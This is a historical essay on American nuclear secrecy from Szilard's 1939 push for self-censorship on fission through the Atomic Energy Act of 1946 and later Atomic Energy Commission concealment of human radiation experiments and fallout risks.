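In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the episode from letters and interviews. Since 1933, Szilard had been looking for a chain reaction, in which a particle that breaks one nucleus releases several more to break others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money because he had patented his ideas, although he had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

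News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Physicists needed to know how many neutrons, if any, a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, because those neutrons could split other nuclei. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the reaction grows. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

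On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but asked for nothing definite and said only that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

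The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed for a delay. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to accept the majority's wish. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep it secret. Both men went along without changing their minds, an approach that Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend.

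On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian friend of Szilard's, cabled the French with a full plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to print. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and American groups in Washington and Illinois joined.

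### Joliot-Curie's refusal

Joliot-Curie cabled back that the proposal not to publish was very reasonable but came too late, and later cabled that he would publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle. His group also expected others to publish if it did not, and feared losing the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were behind the plan. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

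An American news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French result. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth similarly blames a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie accepted an agreement in principle but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. No secrecy pact aimed at Germany could meet that condition, since some of those laboratories were German. He also had grounds to wonder about the Americans' motives, because Columbia had the only other group doing a similar experiment and a delay would have erased the French lead. Szilard's fear was sincere, but his request could easily have looked self-interested to the French.

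On 22 April *Nature* published the French group's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French publication led to official research in both countries.

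This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision undid the restraint of all the others. But the harm it did is hard to measure. German chemists had discovered fission, and according to *Nuclear Fission* (*Proceedings of the American Philosophical Society*, 1986), the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939. Counting the neutrons took skill and a strong neutron source, but German physicists could have done it. Silence in Paris would probably have delayed them by months rather than years.

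### The Breit committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the editors not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that withholding work hurts young scientists more than established ones, and suggested a fund to pay the young ones extra.

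The US government had a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, but it did little. When Szilard raised the issue of secrecy at its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. A month later Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official effort that hardly existed yet, and Turner withheld his paper too.

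On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley describing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Authors could hardly judge the danger of their own papers while colleagues kept related work secret, so there was a good case for letting someone see all the work.

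Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a way to do this through the National Research Council, a body of scientists attached to the National Academy of Sciences. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he mailed them to a small subcommittee, and he then told the editors whether to print them. The subcommittee passed harmless papers and held back the rest. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

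No law required anyone to take part, but Smyth praised the scientists' "complete cooperation", and 237 journals had joined within a year, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

Unlike Ethyl, the physicists named the danger, which was a German bomb. They silenced themselves first and gave up credit that mattered to their careers, whereas Ethyl had asked officials to wait while it sold petrol. They also kept the papers so that others could later check whether the secrecy had been justified. But the restraint soon extended beyond uranium. Breit's subcommittee dealt with uranium, but its parent committee covered every field of possible military interest from the start.

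The reviewers had interests of their own. Several, including Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, were working on uranium and could read results that outsiders could not. In a telephone interview with Weart (1975, *Gregory Breit*), Breit recalled that prejudice had kept Szilard out of the group, and that someone in a high position had doubted the reliability of the physicist Hans Bethe. Breit also thought that many scientists later supported the bomb project partly for their careers. Neither Weart nor Smyth describes a reviewer blocking a rival's paper for personal advantage, though Smyth had worked on the project.

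### Graphite and the German programme

The best-known claimed benefit of this silence concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons, or the chain reaction dies out. The main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made in bulk.

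In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found the absorption low enough to make a graphite reactor look promising. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and concluded that carbon was hardly suitable. The German programme came to depend on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted, as *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts. Germany never built a working reactor. Weart wrote that publishing the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

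This argument assumes that Bothe made an error which the American figure would have exposed. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) checks that assumption against the wartime reports. Bothe measured a neutron absorption of 9.2 millibarns for the best German industrial graphite, made by Siemens. To find how much of this came from impurities, he burned a sample, measured 1.7 for the ash, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3 for carbon, and the modern value is 3.15.

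Most of the excess came from traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Boron had escaped during the burning, by a process that nobody fully understood until the 1950s. If Bothe had seen a low figure from Columbia, he could have realized that his sample was at fault, and this is the best argument that silence mattered.

But German scientists found the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen measured it only months later. Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's measurement directly, though the German physicists reported to the army's ordnance office, which distributed their findings.

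Germany still lacked clean graphite. Both sides had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated their absorption figures by about a fifth, so Park and colleagues recalculated them. The corrected figures are 7.7 millibarns for the Siemens graphite and between 4.1 and 5.5 for the American grades. The best American grades came from an unusually pure petroleum coke found in Pennsylvania. Siemens had imported American coke until January 1940, and later had to use poorer material made from coal. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right about the graphite available to him and that Germany chose heavy water deliberately.

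They also reject Heisenberg's later explanation that air between Bothe's graphite blocks was to blame. Even 1% of air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns, far above what Bothe measured.

*Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), EPJ H's summary of the same research, adds that Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and that the Americans found their purer coke only later that year. If so, the figure Fermi withheld in 1940 was less decisive than it later seemed.

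Silence may therefore have removed one reason for German physicists to look for better graphite, but they would have struggled to get any. French scientists had also committed themselves to heavy water, and the British followed them, without either group relying on Bothe's measurement. Both groups also lacked the Columbia figure, so the secrecy may have misdirected them as well as the Germans.

Germany also had problems besides the moderator. Popp, de Klerk and Reed judge in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026) that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. They think a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940, but the German scientists never understood how such a bomb would work. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum post that uses the episode as a warning about AI, stresses that Germany decided against a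 large bomb programme in 1942.

In April 1940, Briggs's committee discussed a report that a large part of a leading Berlin institute had turned to uranium research. The fear was reasonable on the evidence then available. The danger turned out to be smaller, but nobody in New York could have known this in 1940.

### Flerov and the empty journals

The silence also led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to suspect a secret American programme. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, but their discovery drew no American response. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals and noticed that papers on fission had disappeared. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

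Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific leader, recalled that the lack of any American response to the discovery had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog. Soviet spies had also been sending reports on the British project since 1941, but Soviet scientists could check for themselves in a library that the papers were missing.

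American scientists did little to hide that they were withholding research. TIME reported that the National Academy and the Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice. Another TIME report (1942) said that technical journals had shrunk by as much as half and that exploration of the atom had stopped. Breit's group could approve harmless papers, but as physicists left for war work, there were few papers of any kind to print.

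### From private agreement to state control

In June 1940 President Roosevelt placed Briggs's uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, which organised military research. With the journals closed to most fission work, Briggs's committee became the only way American nuclear scientists could exchange results. Columbia received a $40,000 government contract that November, and a year later 16 projects shared about $300,000. Physicists outside the programme now lacked both funds and information. In 1942 the army began to take over the work. In his 2019 talk *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, Wellerstein said that physicists themselves had ushered in the new era of secrecy.

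The promise of later publication was largely kept. In March 1946, John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared a list of 18 withheld papers, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Many appeared that April, including two from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1951, so the delay did not deprive them of credit.

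Tate was unsure whose permission he needed. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's committee on declassification, told him that a paper was its author's property and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. Tolman still advised him to ask, because the Espionage Act might apply.

Szilard wrote his 1940 reactor paper before the government began to fund uranium research, and chose to withhold it. Years later, in the spring, he asked for it back and tried to publish it. Congress was by then debating who should control atomic information. Szilard compared the paper with the army's declassification guide, itself secret, and found nothing that the rules required him to withhold. The army still asked him to wait, and mentioned objections from the US Patent Office that he did not understand.

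## The fight over control of atomic secrets in the United States, 1945–1946

During the war, physicists kept the atomic bomb secret by agreeing among themselves not to publish, and the army, which ran the bomb programme (the Manhattan Project) from 1942, imposed far stricter rules. Neither arrangement suited peacetime. In the year after Hiroshima, Congress considered two bills on who should control atomic energy and the information about it. The War Department backed the first, and many of the project's scientists campaigned for the second, which became law in August 1946. The second bill ended up harsher on secrecy than the first, though popular accounts often treat its passage as a victory of civilians over generals.

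### The May-Johnson bill

In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee, a secret group that advised on the use of the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a bill. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that Bush and Conant helped draft it. Both men had overseen the bomb project from its early days, so they were shaping the rules for the successor to their own programme.

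President Truman urged Congress on 3 October 1945 to act quickly, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored a bill that provided for a commission of nine part-time members. According to its minutes, the Interim Committee wanted the members to receive a daily allowance instead of a salary. A full-time administrator and a deputy would run the commission's daily operations. These two posts were nominally civilian, but the bill allowed military officers to fill them.

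The commission would have had sole custody of the raw materials, plants, technical information, patents and contracts connected with making fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that powers a bomb. Anyone who violated security would have risked ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine (well over $1 million in today's money), according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, which reproduces an official history.

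May chaired the House Military Affairs Committee and allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, testified along with Bush and Conant. They argued that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. This was a serious argument two months after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even Truman, in a later letter favouring a civilian commission, accepted a government monopoly of fissionable material and called its disadvantages small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or make it.

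Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson, told the committee that atomic energy was too big for any one agency and that the War Department wanted to give up its responsibility for it (Truman Library, 1945). His testimony counts against the view that the army was determined to keep the whole programme for itself, although the department could still have kept its influence if officers had held the senior posts.

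Bush and Conant are also hard to describe as simple defenders of secrecy. In September 1944 they warned Stimson that secrecy could preserve the American lead for only a few years, and proposed a free international exchange of scientific information about atomic energy. They may have supported the bill because they wanted some authority in place quickly.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, "halfheartedly supported" the bill, according to Time. He thought some enforced secrecy was obviously necessary but insisted that total control should not become the "pattern for the future". Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi also found the bill acceptable.

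### The scientists' campaign

The hurried hearing helped turn unease in the laboratories into organised opposition. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the one-day limit a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard had started the campaign for silence on fission in 1939, and Urey had reviewed withheld papers for Gregory Breit's committee, so neither man could have thought all secrecy was wrong. They had accepted it as an emergency measure against a German bomb, and by October 1945 Germany had surrendered.

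Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed an association at each site and set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small Washington office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation, supported them. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. The scientists' protests led May's committee to start overhauling the bill.

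The scientists' best-known complaint was that the bill would continue military control of research. At an extra hearing on 18 October, Szilard and Herbert Anderson, the student who had agreed to hold back his doctoral thesis in 1940, warned that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field. The scientists also objected that the bill required the commission to promote science and the general welfare but gave nobody a way to enforce this.

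A petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge described the commission and its administrator as "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because their own security rules could prevent anyone from disclosing the policies that deserved criticism. The legislation thus gave control over disclosure to the officials who stood to lose from it.

Manhattan Project scientists also predicted, in a manifesto that *The Association of Manhattan District Scientists* summarises, that continued secrecy would prompt other countries to hide their own work. They expected an arms race in a world of "suspicion, fear and even panic". Both the arms race and the fear followed, but this does not prove that American secrecy caused them. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima.

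The scientists had their own interest in openness, much as Groves had in control. They wanted to publish, travel, recruit students and have a say in how the government used their work.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held up the bill in the Senate with a parliamentary manoeuvre. John Snyder, a senior adviser to Truman, listed the bill's faults for the president, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses. By the end of 1945 Truman had withdrawn his support.

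### McMahon's open draft

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, saw a chance to make atomic energy his own issue. He persuaded the Senate to create a special committee and became its chairman. Condon advised the committee, and its members spent much of November and December learning the physics. On 20 December 1945 McMahon introduced a substitute bill, which called for five full-time civilian commissioners and would have placed atomic weapons under civilian control.

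The draft was unusually liberal about information. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, quotes the draft's stated purpose as "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality" in sharing related technical information. The draft's ninth section allowed basic scientific information to be "freely disseminated".

This approach had official support. In his October message to Congress, as Time reported, Truman had said scientists were practically unanimous that the essential theory behind the bomb was already widely known. The government had also published Smyth's long account of the project in August 1945. The skills other countries lacked were mostly in chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, and the draft would still have allowed controls on that kind of technical information.

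But according to *Security Classification of Information*, no one could find a clear line between the science and the technology. The figure for carbon that Fermi had withheld in 1940 was a basic fact of physics that reactor engineers also needed. A rule that allowed the publication of all basic science would have released it, but restricting everything useful for reactors would have kept much of ordinary nuclear physics secret.

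Groves opposed the new bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role. He wanted the armed forces to hold the bombs. He also preferred part-time commissioners, because he expected that more eminent people would agree to serve, according to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*.

Truman sided with McMahon in a letter that the White House released on 2 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). He asked for a full-time commission "composed exclusively of civilians", though former officers could serve on it. He also wanted the law to guarantee "genuine freedom to conduct independent research" and to ensure that controls on information did not stifle science.

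### The spy scandal and restricted data

The next day the American broadcaster Drew Pearson publicly revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which the American and Canadian governments had known about for months. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents about the ring. Canada soon began arresting suspects, and in March the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed atomic information to Soviet agents while working in Canada.

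Wellerstein writes that Groves, the official most insistent on secrecy, himself leaked information about Gouzenko to the press. Groves wasn't very worried about the spies, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important. But in Wellerstein's view, the news helped Groves's case by breaking the campaign against secrecy. Other historians have suggested different sources for Pearson's story, so Groves may not have started the scandal.

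The scandal was still evidence of a real danger, because Soviet agents had been seeking atomic information and at least one scientist had given it to them. The news from Canada reinforced Congress's existing doubts that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough to protect such information. Time's *All Over Again* reported in 1946 that the senators agreed on keeping "the secret", even though scientists insisted there was none to guard. The senators disagreed about whether civilians or the military should guard it.

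In April McMahon's committee made two large changes to the bill. It added a Military Liaison Committee, through which the War and Navy Departments would take part in the new commission's work. It also replaced the section on free dissemination with controls on a new legal category called restricted data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power.

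Government information ordinarily becomes secret when an official examines a document, judges that its release would do harm and stamps it secret. Restricted data requires no such decision. Any information that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until the commission releases it. Officials later called such information "born classified". The definition makes no exception for private people, so a physicist with no government contract, no clearance and no access to secret papers could in principle produce restricted data.

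This breadth was partly an accident of drafting. In replies to readers of *Liminal 1946*, Wellerstein explains that the committee went through several awkward versions. The drafters wanted the commission to enforce secrecy without the power to make things secret, so they had Congress define the secrets in the law itself and left the commission only the power to release them. Wellerstein calls the reasoning "monstrously bad" and the result probably unconstitutional. The drafters did not have private discoveries in mind, because the same law gave the government a monopoly over most nuclear technology and almost everyone in the field already worked for it.

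McMahon defended the tension between the bill's liberal and restrictive halves, saying that finding a policy between the two extremes would produce rational discussion. But scientists unsure whether they could publish had a strong reason to stay silent, because publishing by mistake carried a severe penalty while withholding by mistake only caused delay.

The scientists did little to resist these changes. Their movement had lost momentum by the spring, and Wellerstein thinks most of them simply wanted a law that did not put the military in charge. The amendments satisfied most of the bill's conservative critics and the War Department.

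The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House amended it to require the Federal Bureau of Investigation to investigate every employee with access to restricted data, and raised the maximum penalty to death or life imprisonment for anyone who betrayed that data. It passed its version on 20 July. Negotiators from the two chambers kept both of these amendments but removed most of the others the House had made, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

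### What the scientists won and lost

The table compares the May-Johnson bill with the final act on the scientists' main demands.

| What the scientists wanted | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in charge | Nine part-time commissioners; officers could hold the senior staff posts | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| No military control of policy | No firm barrier | A military committee with a right to be informed and to object |
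| Free publication of basic science | Subject to the commission's security rules | Secret by law if it counts as restricted data, until the commission releases it |
| Milder penalties | Up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine | Up to death or life imprisonment for the gravest offences |
| Support for peaceful research | Vague instructions | A stated aim of the law, second to defence |

The scientists' biggest gain was the transfer of the programme from the army to the commission. The commission took over on 1 January 1947 under David Lilienthal, who had led the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. It also kept custody of the bombs, which shocked military leaders, who then pressed for custody repeatedly, mainly through the Military Liaison Committee (Wellerstein, 2025, *The Most Awful Responsibility*). Truman left almost the entire stockpile with the commission,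 but the military obtained nearly all of it from Eisenhower's presidency onwards (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*).

They lost nearly everything that the December draft had promised on information. The draft had no category like restricted data, so compared with it, the final law is hard to describe as relaxing restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge, as the National WWII Museum concludes it did. That conclusion is not clearly true in comparison with the May-Johnson bill either. Wellerstein judges the final act "much worse" on secrecy, because May-Johnson would have let the commission write rules as the army and navy did, backed by the Espionage Act. Officials could have loosened such rules without asking Congress to change a definition.

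Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the law "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. He thought it gave only the appearance of civilian control, and that much would depend on whom Truman appointed. He was too pessimistic about the commission, which held on to the weapons firmly, but he was right about the secrecy.

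Giving civilians control of secrets does not by itself make anyone more willing to release them, though the usual story also assumes that civilians would want less secrecy than soldiers. The May-Johnson bill had a commission too, and two civilian scientists were among its main advocates. Civilian senators wrote the restricted data clause, and civilian congressmen added the death penalty. The new commissioners also had a reason to be cautious, since they would be held responsible for any leak.

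### Security and the interests of insiders

The case for strict secrecy in 1946 depended on how much was still secret, and spies had already given the Soviet Union a great deal that no American law could take back. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. In December 1946 the American codebreaker Meredith Gardner deciphered part of a wartime Soviet cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos, a sign of a much more serious breach than the Canadian one. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December.

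Stolen plans did not give the Soviet Union everything it needed. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of essays on Wellerstein's 2021 book *Restricted Data*, cites the historian Michael Gordin's point that Soviet glues, washers and solder differed from American ones, so engineers had to establish the properties of their own materials even where they had full American details. Secrecy about manufacturing could therefore slow a rival, and it could protect later designs that no spy had seen. This supports the division in McMahon's draft, which left physics open but guarded engineering, better than it supports a single category for both.

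Spies such as Fuchs and Nunn May were also insiders who had passed official checks. A ban on publishing basic research would not have stopped either. The House added FBI investigations, which addressed the right problem but would have helped only if they had found what earlier checks missed.

An alternative to controlling information was to control uranium. In March 1946 a committee under Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its technical adviser, proposed that an international body own the world's uranium and inspect every plant that used significant amounts of it. Bernard Baruch took a modified version to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union rejected it, and by September Baruch saw no agreement in sight. Stalin would probably have refused any plan with real inspection, but the American government could still control materials and plants at home, and both bills provided for that. Making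 so much physics secret as well probably added only modest security. According to The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein argues more generally in his 2021 book that secrecy has limited value in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

American limits on sharing atomic information immediately hurt Britain and Canada. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Canada had supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory. In secret agreements of 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt had promised Churchill close cooperation that would continue after the war. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) ended most of this cooperation by barring exchanges even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. McMahon later said that he would not have written the law this way if he had known of the wartime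 agreements. Truman's officials knew of them, but because the agreements were secret, Congress did not know that the law broke Roosevelt's promise.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The cut-off was one of several reasons for the decision, as British leaders also wanted the standing a bomb would bring. The cut-off may also have helped American security. Fuchs had returned to Britain in the summer of 1946 to work at its new atomic laboratory, and he kept passing information to the Soviet Union until 1949. Anything the Americans shared with that laboratory might have reached Moscow, although nobody in Washington knew this when Congress voted.

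The evidence that the project's managers used secrecy for their own ends is strongest for Groves, if he did publicise a spy ring that barely worried him while Congress was considering a bill he opposed. But he still lost control of both the programme and the bombs. The restricted data clause did not come from the War Department's bill, and fear of the Soviet Union explains most of the votes for the clause. The institution that gained most from it was the new commission, which did not exist when the senators wrote it. The commission would own the plants, run the research and decide which facts about them the public could learn.

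The Atomic Energy Commission also adopted the army's system for declassifying information at its first meeting, held at Oak Ridge in November 1946. Groves had asked leading project scientists to write rules for releasing information in November 1945, when he realised that Congress would not pass a law soon, and the army's declassification office had begun full operation the following March.

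## What American nuclear secrecy concealed after 1946

From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission decided which restricted data the public could see. Its officials guarded real weapon secrets, but they also hid experiments on hospital patients because they feared lawsuits.

### Information born secret

Under the law in 1980, a private engineer working at home who found a cheaper way to enrich uranium had produced restricted data. She could keep her notes, and nobody could make her submit an article for approval. But she had to report the invention to the government or apply for a patent, and officials could then have the patent office keep the application secret. If she published with reason to believe that her work would help a foreign country, she risked ten years in prison. A court could also forbid publication in advance. The House Committee on Government Operations describes these rules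 in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a study of official secrecy over private research.

For years the commission avoided testing whether the act applied to private work. In 1947 the Attorney General advised that Congress had probably meant it to, but suggested adding a few words to the act to remove doubt, which Congress never did. The question rarely arose because the commission let companies see restricted data only under contracts that bound them to its rules.

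In 1960 several companies began to explore their own research on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium. The commission's staff later drafted a regulation for privately produced secrets. Justice Department lawyers doubted in 1965 that the act authorised it, and the commission gave up after several more drafts. When a Michigan company's research on laser fusion touched on bomb physics in 1969, the commission went back to unpaid contracts that bound the signer to secrecy.

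Many engineers and lawyers wanted a narrower rule. Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York City bar told Congress in 1953 that atomic information should be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or the commission showed a reason to withhold it. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified in 1957 that only the declassification staff knew for certain what was secret, so outsiders dared to print only what they knew was out of date. A panel advising Congress had proposed in 1956 that automatic secrecy be limited to the design, manufacture and use of weapons.

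The commission objected that this would take from a civilian agency its "practically exclusive power" to decide which atomic information to protect, and would let the military classify reactor technology. The commission was partly defending its own authority, although the military might well have been stricter. Its director of classification had given a better reason in 1953, that reactors can also make bomb material. But the House Committee says that by the late 1950s the security interest in power reactors was essentially to protect American interests in the international reactor market.

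### The plutonium injections and the 1947 memo

In late 1993 newspapers reported that government doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium in the 1940s to learn how the body handles it. President Clinton appointed 14 private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate this and other radiation research, and ordered federal agencies to open their files to them. The committee published its findings in 1995 in the *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* and the much longer *ACHRE Report*.

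In December 1946 a medical official of the wartime project recommended releasing a paper on two of the injected patients, because the existing rules allowed it. A declassification officer at the new commission disagreed. He thought the patients had probably consented, but the paper contained no statement of consent. He warned that its cold scientific manner would have a very poor effect on the public and that the experimenters and the government were open to a "devastating lawsuit". The commission made the paper secret again in March 1947.

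On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood made this reasoning a general instruction in a memo that the Advisory Committee identified. He wanted to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). He wanted such documents classified "secret". The memo is unusually direct evidence of motive, comparable to the tobacco companies' internal papers.

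That same month the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions for future experiments. Doctors had to expect a possible benefit to the patient, and two of them had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he asked for written "informed consent". But officials also used these conditions, which were meant to protect patients, to decide which old experiments they could disclose. All 17 plutonium injections given before Wilson's letters failed to meet the conditions, so they stayed secret.

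Two division directors at Argonne, a government laboratory near Chicago, saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the papers, but the commission still refused. In 1950 scientists completed a fuller report on the injections, and its data became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures. The public could not obtain the report until 1971.

Because of the same fears, public relations and insurance staff also checked other medical reports before release until at least April 1949. The insurance branch once worried that a paper "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees". Meanwhile, the commission told the public that only national security justified secrecy. The Advisory Committee found that officials had similar concerns about public relations in the 1950s, and officials reportedly cited such concerns again in the early 1970s to withhold details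 of the plutonium injections.

In the officials' defence, the rules let them classify information to protect the government's "prestige" as well as its security until a presidential order in 1951 limited classification to national security. The Advisory Committee acknowledged that some officials may have seen bad publicity as a security danger because it could reduce public support for the programme. They may have sincerely believed this, but it let them treat a threat to the commission as a matter of national security.

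The commission also did not hide most of its medical work. Officials rarely classified research on human subjects after about 1950, and by 1955 less than 5% of the commission's medical programme was classified. The Advisory Committee identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments conducted between 1944 and 1974, most of which used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably hurt nobody. The committee found only a few cases in which secrecy had kept patients or their families from seeking redress, the outcome the 1947 memo was meant to produce.

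Uranium miners suffered far more. The government studied them as they worked and knew that radon in the mines exceeded known hazardous levels, but it neither required ventilation nor adequately warned them. At least several hundred died of lung cancer. The government did not need to classify anything to keep the miners uninformed, which suggests that reforming classification alone would not have saved them.

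### Fallout

The United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission had a sound reason to keep some measurements of the radioactive debris secret, because a rival can learn from debris how a bomb works. But that reason did not apply to the radiation doses of people living downwind, and the commission repeatedly assured them that the tests were safe.

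In the spring of 1953 more than 4,000 sheep died in Utah and Nevada after a series of nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission blamed malnutrition and other ordinary causes, and the sheep owners lost a lawsuit in 1956. In 1982 the same judge, A. Sherman Christensen, ruled that government officials had deceived his court by concealing evidence that radiation might have contributed to the deaths. An appeals court overturned his ruling, so the owners never won compensation from the courts.

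The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to tell photographic film manufacturers where fallout was likely to land, because fallout fogged their film. It gave dairy farmers no such forecasts, although children took in radioactive iodine mainly through milk. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, most of them curable. The range is wide partly because nobody measured most people's exposure at the time.

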